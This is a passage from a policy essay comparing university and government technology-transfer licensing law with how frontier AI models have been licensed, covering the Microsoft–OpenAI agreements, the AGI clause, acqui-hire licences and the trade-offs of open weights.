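# Exclusive licensing of advanced AI and the lessons of public-interest technology transfer

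## How a licence divides control of a funded invention

Technology transfer is the movement of research results out of the laboratory into use. Much of it needs no licence, as when graduates take jobs in industry, scientists publish, or professors advise companies. But when somebody holds legal rights in a result, others need permission, called a licence, to use it. The rights holder is the licensor, and the party receiving permission is the licensee. US universities signed 9,350 new licence and option agreements in 2018, according to *Academic Technology Transfer* (Contreras, 2022).

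A university, charity or government agency often holds an invention it cannot develop itself. For example, it may own the patent on a promising molecule but have no factory and no money for clinical trials. It can grant one company an exclusive licence, which allows only that company to use the invention and usually excludes even the owner, except for uses the owner has reserved. Protection from competitors may persuade the company to pay for development, but the company then largely decides how fast the product arrives and what it costs. The owner can instead grant nonexclusive licences, which leave it free to license others. This prevents any single company from controlling the invention, but the owner may not find a company willing to invest in it.

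The same choice arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A nonprofit or public body may hold rights in such a model but lack the computers to run it for the public. It must then decide whether to license the model to one company or several, and which safety and access conditions to attach before it gives up control.

### The separate choices in one licence

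Licences can be exclusive to different degrees. *Programs Enabling Deep Technology Transfer from National Labs* (Arai, Fahim and colleagues, 2022) describes co-exclusive licences, in which several organisations share the exclusive right, and partially exclusive licences, which are exclusive only within a particular market or territory. A firm that is not ready to commit can take an option instead. The laboratory then promises, usually for six months to a year, not to license the invention to anyone else while the firm writes a business plan or recruits a team.

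The other terms decide how much the licensee actually gets. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Government-Owned Inventions* covers most of these terms for inventions that the US government owns, and serves as an official checklist.

| Term | What the parties settle | US rule for government-owned inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Which purposes or markets the permission covers | The agency may license all fields or only some |
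| Territory | Where the licensee may make or sell products | The agency may name specific areas; licensees who sell in the US must normally manufacture there |
| Duration | When the permission ends | The agreement must specify a period |
| Sublicensing | Whether the licensee may pass the permission on | Only with the agency's approval, and the agency receives a copy |
| Diligence milestones | Which development steps the licensee must reach, and by when | The licensee must carry out its development plan within a reasonable time |
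| Royalties | What the licensee pays | The agency may charge royalties, take other consideration or ask for nothing |
| Reserved rights | What the licensor keeps | Under an exclusive licence the government keeps free use for itself, and can require sublicences for health or safety needs |
| Reporting and audit | What the licensor can find out | The licensee reports periodically, but only as far as the agency needs to check compliance |
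| Termination | When the licensor can take the rights back | Grounds include failure to develop, false statements and substantial breach; the licensee first has 30 days to fix the breach or object |

Milestones matter most when the licence is exclusive, because an exclusive licensee that does nothing keeps everybody else out. The licensor also has to learn of a missed milestone, and an audit clause helps by letting it inspect records instead of relying on the licensee's own account. The federal rules require reports but leave any right of inspection to the individual agreement. They also keep the development plan and the reports confidential, so an outsider cannot check whether a licensee is keeping its promises.

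Universities need to reserve research rights explicitly because US patent law has no general exemption for using patented methods in noncommercial research, as Contreras explains, though many academics believe it does. A university that signs away exclusive rights without an exception could need its own licensee's permission to continue its work. In 2007 eleven research universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges published a set of licensing principles, the Nine Points document, which advises universities to reserve research use for themselves and for all other nonprofit and government bodies. Licensees usually accept the principle but disagree about how far it extends, especially when a university laboratory also collaborates with their competitors. The parties also negotiate over publication. One model clause gives the licensee 30 days to review a manuscript and lets it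 delay publication by up to 60 more to allow time for patent filings.

A licensor can grant the exclusive right to sell a product but not to make or use it, which leaves other research institutions free to produce their own noncommercial versions. It can also limit the licence to existing patents and exclude later improvements.

In a hypothetical case, a university patents a coating that stops bacteria from growing on surfaces. Medical implants with the coating would need expensive clinical trials, so the university gives one device maker an exclusive licence for implants for twelve years, on condition that a trial starts by the end of year three. Food packaging needs much less work, so the university offers a nonexclusive licence for that use to any manufacturer that will pay a 2% royalty. Because each licence covers only one use of the patent, the university can take back the implant rights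 if the device maker misses its trial date, without affecting the packaging firms.

Purdue University did something close to this with a healing material that its researchers developed from pig intestine. Darling and Friedlander recount in *Intellectual Property* that Purdue licensed the material to two companies for orthopaedic uses and to another for hernia repair, and that a fourth bought an option on all the remaining applications. Such a division works only while the licensor can tell one use from another, which is easy enough with orthopaedics and hernia repair but harder with a technology that serves many purposes at once.

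### Government ownership before 1980

Before 1980 the US government had no single policy on inventions from research it funded. Some agencies claimed ownership, some left it with the funding recipient, and some did not specify. According to a U.S. Senate report (1959), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare preferred to publish its results freely rather than patent them. Kreeger's early law article described the opposite pattern for federal research as a whole, with most patents going to private industry and the government keeping only a nonexclusive licence. In practice, anyone could use the inventions that did pass to the government.

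Universities wanted firmer rights, so nonprofit institutions, led by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, negotiated Institutional Patent Agreements, which let those with approved patent policies keep title to their inventions. These agreements covered only work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, according to the National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011). For work funded by any other agency, a university had to ask for specific approval, and agencies varied widely in how fast they answered.

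By the time Congress acted, the government had accumulated about 30,000 patents and had licensed only about 5% of them commercially. Reformers treated this figure as proof that government ownership left inventions idle, but it is poor evidence that they were idle for lack of exclusive licences. A presidential policy statement of August 1971 had already aimed to bring government-owned inventions into use quickly, and the Energy Research and Development Administration's 1977 licensing regulations, which cite that statement, allowed both exclusive and nonexclusive licences. If contractors often kept the patents they valued, the government's stock may also have held a disproportionate number of inventions that nobody wanted. Opponents of reform objected that taxpayers would pay once for the research and again for the products.

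### What the Bayh-Dole Act changed

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave universities, other nonprofits and small businesses the right to keep title to inventions they make with federal money, known in the Act as subject inventions. Under section 202 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* (2012), the recipient must disclose the invention to the funding agency, decide within two years whether to keep title, and file for patents. If it fails at any of these steps, the government may take title. In 1983 President Reagan extended the policy to all government contractors except large for-profit contractors of the Department of Energy and NASA, which remained under older rules.

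The Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011) that an invention belongs first to its inventor, and that the Act only lets a university keep what it has already acquired. A Stanford researcher had signed a form in which he agreed to assign his inventions to the university. He later visited a company called Cetus to learn a laboratory technique, and signed a form there saying that he "do[es] hereby assign" his rights to Cetus. Roche bought the relevant business from Cetus and sold HIV tests based on the work, and Stanford sued. The Court read the Act's phrase "invention of the contractor" to mean an invention that the contractor owns. An invention the university never owned would then not be a subject invention, and the public conditions described below would not apply to it. A funder that relies on such conditions therefore has an interest in its grantees' employment contracts.

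Congress attached several conditions to title. The broadest is an own-use licence, which lets the funding agency use the invention, or have somebody use it on the government's behalf, anywhere in the world without paying royalties. The agency keeps this right even if a company holds an exclusive licence, so it could hire a different manufacturer to supply the government. But the own-use licence gives that manufacturer no general right to sell to the public. For wider access, the Act provides a march-in right, which lets agencies require further licences in certain circumstances. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) confirms that agencies have never exercised it.

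Universities must also share royalties with the inventors and spend the rest, after expenses, on research or education. Stanford, for example, takes 15% of net licence income for its technology transfer office and splits the remainder equally among inventors, their departments and the university. Licensors must normally prefer small firms, and a firm with exclusive US rights must manufacture substantially in the United States unless the agency waives the requirement. An agency can also deny the recipient title by declaring exceptional circumstances before it signs the funding agreement. NIH did so several times in the decade before 2011.

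Only the funding agency can act on most of these conditions. In *Ciba-Geigy v. Alza* (1992), which Contreras discusses, a company held an exclusive licence from the University of California for nicotine patches and was making its product in Germany. When it sued a competitor for infringement, the competitor argued that the breach of the US manufacturing condition had invalidated the licence. The court held that the licence stood until the agency chose to act, which the agency had shown no interest in doing.

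The original Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-517* (1980), also limited how long exclusivity could last. A nonprofit could give a larger company an exclusive licence for at most five years from the first commercial sale or eight years from the date of the licence, whichever came first. Time spent waiting for regulatory clearance did not count, the agency could approve a longer term, and a sale in one field of use did not start the five-year period in another. Congress deleted the cap in 1984, as *Notable 1984 amendments to Section 202 and 203 of the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024), by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, shows. A university can now grant exclusivity for the whole life of a patent.

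### The stricter test for inventions the government owns

Federal agencies also run about 300 laboratories of their own, and they face a test that universities do not when they license government-owned inventions. Section 209 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code permits an exclusive licence only if it is a "reasonable and necessary incentive" to attract the investment that practical use requires, or otherwise to promote public use. The agency must find that the applicant's plans and abilities will serve the public, and that the exclusivity is no broader than the incentive reasonably requires. The applicant must commit to practical application within a reasonable time, and the licence must not tend to lessen competition substantially.

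The U.S. Code also requires the agency to give public notice at least 15 days before it grants the licence and to consider the comments it receives. Nonexclusive licences and inventions from cooperative research agreements with companies are exempt from this notice. Objectors can appeal only if they responded to the notice in time and can show that the decision may harm them by denying them a chance to help commercialise the invention. A rival developer could meet that standard, but a patient worried about the price of a drug probably could not.

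The 1980 version of the test was stricter because it also required the agency to find that nonexclusive licensing had not brought the invention into use, or was not likely to do so quickly. Congress dropped that separate finding when it rewrote the section in 2000. The word "necessary" still suggests that nonexclusive licensing must be inadequate, but an agency no longer has to make that finding explicitly.

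Universities have no comparable duty when they license subject inventions. They need not publish a notice or show that any company required exclusivity before it would invest. Universities and other institutions of higher education also receive the largest share of federal funding for basic and applied research, about $42 billion of the roughly $102 billion committed in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. The Nine Points document, which more than a hundred institutions have adopted, urges universities to grant only the rights needed for development, but it is not binding. Some public laboratories have more restrictive policies. KEK, Japan's high-energy physics laboratory, licenses its own patents nonexclusively and allows exclusivity only for a limited period, to a company that co-owns the patent, as Arai and colleagues describe.

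### What charitable funders can ask for

The Bayh-Dole Act does not apply to charitable money. A foundation that pays for research has only the rights it negotiates, and its bargaining power is greatest before it pays. If federal funds also supported the work, the Act's conditions apply too.

Charities usually provide funding through grants, which the recipient does not repay. In the grant agreement, a charity can ask the recipient to publish its results, report inventions, share royalties, obtain consent before granting an exclusive licence, or supply poor users at affordable prices. It can also ask for a licence that takes effect if the recipient abandons the project, so that it can pass the work to somebody else. Ownership is harder to obtain. The National Research Council found that most universities try to keep title regardless of who pays, partly because several funders often support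 the same research and divided ownership would be difficult to manage.

A programme-related investment is the main alternative when the developer is a company. It is a loan, share purchase or guarantee that a foundation makes mainly to advance its charitable purpose, without profit as a significant motive. The foundation can ask for everything a grant-maker can, as well as an investor's rights, such as repayment, regular financial information and perhaps a seat on the board. It can also require the company to buy back its shares or repay early if the company drops the charitable part of the plan. These remedies recover money but do not by themselves give anyone else access to the technology, so a foundation that cares about continued access also needs a licence clause.

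Tax law further constrains charities that hold patents themselves. To keep its exemption as a scientific organisation, a US research charity that retains more than an insubstantial share of its patents must make them available to the public. Darling and Friedlander, writing for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the late 1990s, explain that an exclusive licence meets this requirement only if it is the only practicable way to use the invention for the public's benefit. Their example is a drug or device with so small a market that no manufacturer would tool up to produce it if a competitor might take some of the sales. On paper this test is stricter than the one for federal laboratories, but Darling and Friedlander knew of no precedent interpreting it.

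The IRS held in Revenue Ruling 76-296 that research sponsored by a company can still count as research in the public interest if the sponsor has the right to own the resulting patents, provided the research organisation publishes its findings adequately and on time. The public can then read how the invention works but may still need the sponsor's permission to use it.

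## How frontier AI has been licensed since 2019

A patent has to describe the invention, so even people who have no right to use it can read how it works. Frontier AI developers usually disclose much less. Their most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Most leading developers keep the weights secret because anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer can still sell use of the model by running it in a data centre and answering customers' requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). A licensor therefore has to decide whether to hand over a copy of the weights, as well as how many firms to license.

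The best-documented case is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. The contracts are largely confidential, so outsiders know them through company announcements, court testimony and press reports.

### The 2019 investment and the GPT-3 licence

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider through its Azure service. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for commercialising them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

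OpenAI gave up little control over its technology at this stage. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Microsoft was likely to get some of its cash back as payments for Azure.

Microsoft wanted more than a financial return from its investment in OpenAI. Its executives made the case to the board in a June 2019 memo, an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to GeekWire. They warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI, and that gaps in experience and talent would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build its own programme. They also wanted a customer whose demands would show them what infrastructure Azure needed. Microsoft was paying for research that OpenAI had not yet done, whereas a company that licenses a university's patent can usually examine the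 invention first.

The first licence for a named model followed in September 2020 and covered GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) described the same deal without the word "exclusive" and assured developers that they could keep using GPT-3 through OpenAI's own API. Neither company explained what the exclusivity covered. Probably only Microsoft could take the model itself and build it into its products, while everyone else could send it text and get text back. OpenAI had in effect reserved the right to offer hosted access, much as a university reserves the right to use an invention for research when it licenses it.

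### The AGI clause

Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause let OpenAI raise money on its earlier models without giving an investor the technology it considered most consequential. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and observers saw this as leverage to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

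The charter's definition of AGI gave the two companies no way to measure it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that they adopted a financial test in an unpublished 2023 agreement. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI then had a "capped-profit" structure, which limited investors' returns, so Microsoft's rights would end when the technology could pay those investors in full. The companies could still have disagreed about whether the test was met, because they would have had to estimate a system's future profits.

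The original Bayh-Dole Act also limited how long exclusivity could last, but the period ran from the first commercial sale or the date of the licence, which both parties could verify. Nobody could say when the AGI clause would take effect. OpenAI would also have had to invoke it against the company that supplied most of its capital and computers. A Microsoft executive acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, though it had never refused a request.

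### The October 2025 terms

The companies had already loosened the cloud arrangement in January 2025, when Microsoft exchanged its general exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. A larger renegotiation followed as OpenAI prepared to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft supported the change and held a stake of about 27% afterward, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) published the main licence terms on October 28, and Microsoft announced a further amendment on April 27, 2026.

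| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Microsoft has rights through 2032, nonexclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft's rights end in 2030 or at verified AGI, whichever comes first | The companies announced nothing on this |
| Deciding whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The announced terms no longer depend on AGI |
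| Where OpenAI can offer its API | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms greatly weakened the AGI clause. OpenAI lost the power to decide on its own that AGI had arrived. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft would have kept access to the models, including those built after AGI. OpenAI said that "appropriate safety guardrails" would apply to those later models but did not define the guardrails.

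OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use as research methods, but not model architecture, weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's rights to the architecture, weights and code last through 2032. A company needs them to run and adapt a model on its own computers, which a customer with only API access cannot do.

OpenAI became free to develop some products with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, but OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to a limit on computing power. OpenAI described that limit as significantly above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so it probably did not constrain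 Microsoft at first.

### The end of exclusivity

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and its cloud service would be the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips.

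In a joint statement that Microsoft published the same day, it and OpenAI said that the terms between them had not changed. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, the contract's definition of AGI stayed the same, and OpenAI would still share revenue from its partnerships with other cloud providers. They also clarified how they divided the market. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the model handles each request without keeping anything from earlier ones. Even calls that arose from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure.

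This was a field-of-use restriction based on a technical property of the service. It was harder to apply than Purdue's division between orthopaedics and hernia repair, because a service that remembers a user's work may still send stateless requests to the underlying model. According to the press report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plans with Amazon would breach the Azure contract, and this led to the next renegotiation. Microsoft did not sue OpenAI, and the arrangement lasted two months.

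Under the April amendment, OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, and Amazon soon moved to offer its models. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but an AGI declaration could no longer interrupt its access or income. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI models on Azure, reportedly 20%. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, Foley and The Decoder all concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The amendment also capped OpenAI's payments. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028.

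Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company would "fully exploit" its remaining rights (eWeek, *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The relationship therefore remained valuable without exclusivity, but the figure probably includes OpenAI's own spending on Azure, so it does not measure the value of the licence alone.

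Other cloud companies can now sell OpenAI's products, but the April announcement mentions no other firm with rights as broad as Microsoft's.

The licence does not appear to have changed since April, but the two companies have clashed over customers in China. OpenAI refuses to sell its models to most Chinese companies, while Microsoft sets its own policy and sells them there through Azure. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI models. In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* described talks on about $500 million of additional spending.

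*ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) says that OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms are distilling its models, using the models' answers to train rivals. The Information did not report that ByteDance had done this. US lawmakers then sought a briefing from Microsoft, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). OpenAI's sales policy evidently does not bind Microsoft, its licensee. To keep its models out of a market, a licensor would need to restrict territory or customers in the licence itself, preferably before the licensee has built a business there.

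### Licences that come with the staff

Since 2024, large technology companies have also paid for nonexclusive licences to smaller firms' technology while hiring those firms' leading staff. The earliest prominent example in frontier AI was Microsoft's deal with Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi. Groq's deal took the same form, although Groq designs chips for running AI models.

| Deal | Reported value | Who moved | What stayed behind |
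|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of three co-founders and most of the staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The coding product and most of the staff |
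| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | The company and its cloud service |

In these deals, the new employer needs a licence to continue the engineers' earlier work, because engineers who change employers may not take their old firm's confidential code and methods with them. The payment for the licence can also give the smaller firm's investors much of what they would have received from a sale.

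The smaller firm remains free to license its technology to others, but a second licensee may get much less out of it. A skilled outsider can often work from a published patent, whereas much of what makes an AI system work is in unpublished code and in the experience of the people who trained it. If those people have all gone to the first licensee, a second may receive files that it cannot develop further, and a model loses commercial value quickly if nobody improves it. This is effective exclusivity, in which the licence is nonexclusive on paper but only one firm can use the technology in practice.

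How far this happens varies between deals. Inflection lost most of the people who could have built its next model, and it stopped competing at the frontier. Character.AI kept its service running but moved away from training its own large models. Windsurf is the best counterexample. Within days of Google's deal, another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business, including its product, its intellectual property and most of its employees. A rival did obtain the technology, though without the leaders Google had hired. Whether a licence is effectively exclusive depends on which people and records a second licensee could still get, as well as on what the contract permits.

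A broad licence to everything a developer owns can also affect which companies are willing to join that developer. OpenAI had earlier agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology might have extended to Windsurf's.

The nonexclusive label can matter for US merger review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the federal antitrust agencies before large acquisitions of shares or assets and then wait, usually for 30 days. The basic threshold was $126.4 million in 2025. The agencies can treat an exclusive licence as the acquisition of an asset, because the licensor gives up the right to use the technology or to let others use it. A nonexclusive licence normally requires no notification because the licensor keeps that right. Hiring people is not an acquisition of assets either. A company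 could therefore pay billions for a nonexclusive licence and a firm's team without the advance review that buying the whole firm would require, even at a much lower price.

US agencies can challenge an acquisition that threatens competition however it is labelled, even if nobody had to notify them of it. Their rules also require them to disregard arrangements made to avoid notification. Authorities elsewhere may also disregard the label, as Britain's did when it decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger. But an agency that learns of a deal from the news has lost time, and it is difficult to restore the smaller firm as a competitor once its staff have moved and started work on the buyer's products.

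### Access that the developer can withdraw

Most customers of frontier AI never receive the model weights. They pay for hosted access, which the developer can end by blocking their requests.

OpenAI used this power in a dispute over Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because X, the social network now part of SpaceX, had breached a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought X. A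 Cursor co-founder replied that the companies were discussing a solution.

A change-of-control clause lets a licensor that has chosen its licensee carefully prevent a buyer from acquiring the licence along with the company. The licensor can also use the clause against a competitor. SpaceX develops its own AI models, and Musk had recently lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the decision was about compliance. The effect on Cursor's users was likely to be limited as long as they could switch to other models. Within hours Anthropic, another leading developer, said it would increase the computing power behind its Claude models in Cursor. A firm that depended on a single developer would have been in a much weaker position.

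Developers have also restricted access because they considered a model dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, because it was concerned that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released progressively larger versions, shared the model with a few research partners, and published the full weights that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

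Anthropic made a more selective release in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to about a dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

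Such a release resembles the co-exclusive licences that some national laboratories grant, but those laboratories limit the number of licensees so that each has enough incentive to invest, whereas Anthropic limited it to give defenders a head start. Its partners had hosted access, so Anthropic could monitor their use and end their access. It also chose the partners itself, and several were among the world's largest technology companies. Organisations outside the group had to wait, even if they ran software with the same flaws. A federal laboratory would have to give public notice and consider objections before granting a comparable privilege over a government-owned patent.

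### Downloadable weights

Some developers publish the weights instead, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model, but the licence terms vary. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 for noncommercial use, and within about a week somebody had leaked the weights online. That July it allowed most companies to use the next version, Llama 2, commercially. But it prohibited certain harmful uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which excluded its largest competitors unless Meta agreed. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the far more permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model provided they keep the copyright notice.

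An earlier exclusive licence can prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights, because a licensee that has paid for exclusivity will not want others to have the model. The October 2025 agreement expressly permits OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. OpenAI had already released two such models that August, so this provision may have confirmed or widened an existing permission.

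Publishing a model's weights makes it very difficult for one company to control access, but the developer also loses most of its practical control. It can sue users who break the licence if it can identify them. It can stop distributing a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

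## Three views on who should receive a licence

A university, charity or public agency has to justify its licensing to the people whose money paid for the research, whereas a company deciding whether to publish its model's weights answers mainly to its investors. Some think the public gains most when one firm has secure exclusive rights, because otherwise nobody will turn the invention into a product. Others want as many licensees as possible, because the public has already paid for the research once. A third group accepts exclusivity only if the licensor attaches enforceable conditions. Most of the argument has been about patents and medicines, but each position has a counterpart for AI.

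### Exclusivity as an incentive to invest

University research usually ends long before a product exists. Somebody has to test the invention, work out how to manufacture it and find customers, and many attempts fail. C4IP (2025), a coalition that promotes strong intellectual property rights, argues that a licence backed by the university's ownership of the invention lets a company take that risk because it can expect a return if it succeeds. Without such protection, competitors could wait to see which inventions worked and copy those, while the first company paid for the failures.

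A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose development costs 100 and has a 20% chance of success. A sole licensee would earn 700 from a successful product, while each of several competing licensees would earn only 250, because competition lowers the price and divides the sales. A firm's expected profit is the chance of success multiplied by its earnings from a successful product, minus the development cost.

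| Development cost | Expected profit of a sole licensee | Expected profit of each competing licensee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% × 700 − 100 = +40 | 20% × 250 − 100 = −50 |
| 20 | 20% × 700 − 20 = +120 | 20% × 250 − 20 = +30 |

When development costs 100, only a sole licensee expects a profit, so nonexclusive licensing would leave the invention unused. When it costs 20, competing licensees also expect a profit, so exclusivity is unnecessary. A firm would still ask for exclusive rights, because they would raise its expected profit from 30 to 120. A licensor therefore cannot treat the request as proof of need. The law professors Ian Ayres and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette have proposed that universities test whether exclusivity is needed by offering nonexclusive licences first.

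Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, gave a broader defence of exclusive rights. Under his "prospect theory", a patent rewards the inventor, as economists had long held, but also gives its owner control over the development still to come. Much of that development may remain when the patent is granted, because an inventor can obtain one as soon as the invention works at all, often years before anyone can sell it. Xerography was patentable in 1937 but did not become a commercial product until 1950, and the zip fastener took from 1891 to 1923.

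Kitch compared this to a mining claim in the American West. A prospector who found signs of ore on public land could claim the exclusive right to mine it without showing that the ore was worth digging up. Few people think such claims reduced ore production, and Kitch argued that patents need not reduce the use of a technology either.

Exclusive control has several advantages in this account. Firms often do research in secret, so several may explore the same idea and reach the same dead end. A patent owner can coordinate them, since few firms will invest heavily in improving an invention without first making a deal with its owner. The owner can also invest in working out manufacturing methods or teaching customers what the product does, which would be riskier without a patent because competitors could freely copy that knowledge. A patent also makes negotiation easier. The seller of a secret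 has to reveal it before a buyer can judge its value, whereas a patent owner can explain the invention and still stop the buyer from using it.

But Kitch was writing about patent owners, who can coordinate several licensees. The theory supports an exclusive licence only when a company would manage development better than the university. It also fits well with diligence milestones, because a miner had to do some work on a claim every year to keep it. Some of the advantages depend on the patent being public. Other developers can learn little from secret weights that would save them from duplicating the work, so the theory gives weaker support to exclusive rights in frontier AI.

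The best-known political advocate of this view is Joseph Allen, who worked for Senator Birch Bayh on the 1980 Act and now directs the Bayh-Dole Coalition. In an interview with IP Protection Matters, Allen recalled finding that when the government took the rights to NIH-funded inventions, none had become a new drug. He saw open access as giving the results away, because competitors had the same access to the research as anyone else.

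Allen's main concern today is that the government might change the terms after a company has invested. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) wrote to the White House science office asking it to withdraw draft 2023 guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. The coalition accepts march-in as a remedy when a company fails to develop an invention, but it argues that using it to control prices would deter investors.

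The worked example shows how this could happen even if no agency ever acted. Suppose the firm believes there is an even chance that the government will license competitors if its product succeeds. The expected payoff from success falls from 700 to 475, the average of 700 and 250, and the firm's expected profit falls from +40 to −5, so it will not invest. If the firm puts the chance of intervention at 10%, however, it still expects a profit of 31, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely investors think intervention is.

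Universities make a similar argument against sharing their licensing income with the government. The AAU, which represents leading American research universities, opposes a proposal by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the government to take 50% of that income (AAU 2025). It warns that this would discourage venture capitalists from backing university start-ups. The charge would fall on the university rather than the start-up, so any effect on investors would be mostly indirect. The Bayh-Dole Coalition argues, more plausibly, that universities would patent and license fewer inventions if they had to share royalties, because most technology transfer offices barely break even or lose money. Both groups are defending universities' freedom to choose their own terms, which is compatible with nonexclusive licensing.

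### Fewer copies of a dangerous model

The investment argument applies to some AI licences more than others. A finished model already works, so a licensee may need to spend relatively little before selling its first product, which resembles the case where development costs 20. Paying for models that do not exist yet, as Microsoft did when it invested in OpenAI in 2019, is closer to the case where development costs 100.

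Another argument for exclusivity is that the weights are less likely to be stolen if fewer organisations hold them. A thief could run a dangerous model without the developer's safeguards. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 14% with three holders and 40% with ten. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, therefore advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access.

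Fewer holders may also be easier to supervise. Inspectors can learn one company's systems more thoroughly than ten companies', and a sole licensee faces no pressure from rival licensees to cut its safety tests short. Having several holders also creates a danger that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. If ten firms held a model's weights, one could go ahead with a use that the other nine judged too dangerous.

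These arguments mainly support limiting the number of copies of the weights. A developer can do that and still serve many customers by selling hosted access. Custody justifies an exclusive licence only if the licensee needs its own copy. Even then, the licensor could keep serving other firms through its API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

### Many licensees for research the public has funded

One argument for many licensees is that knowledge costs little to share, and one firm's use of a manufacturing method does not stop another firm from using it. A monopoly on a publicly funded invention makes taxpayers pay twice, as opponents of the Bayh-Dole Act objected, and it shuts out people who could have afforded the product at a competitive price.

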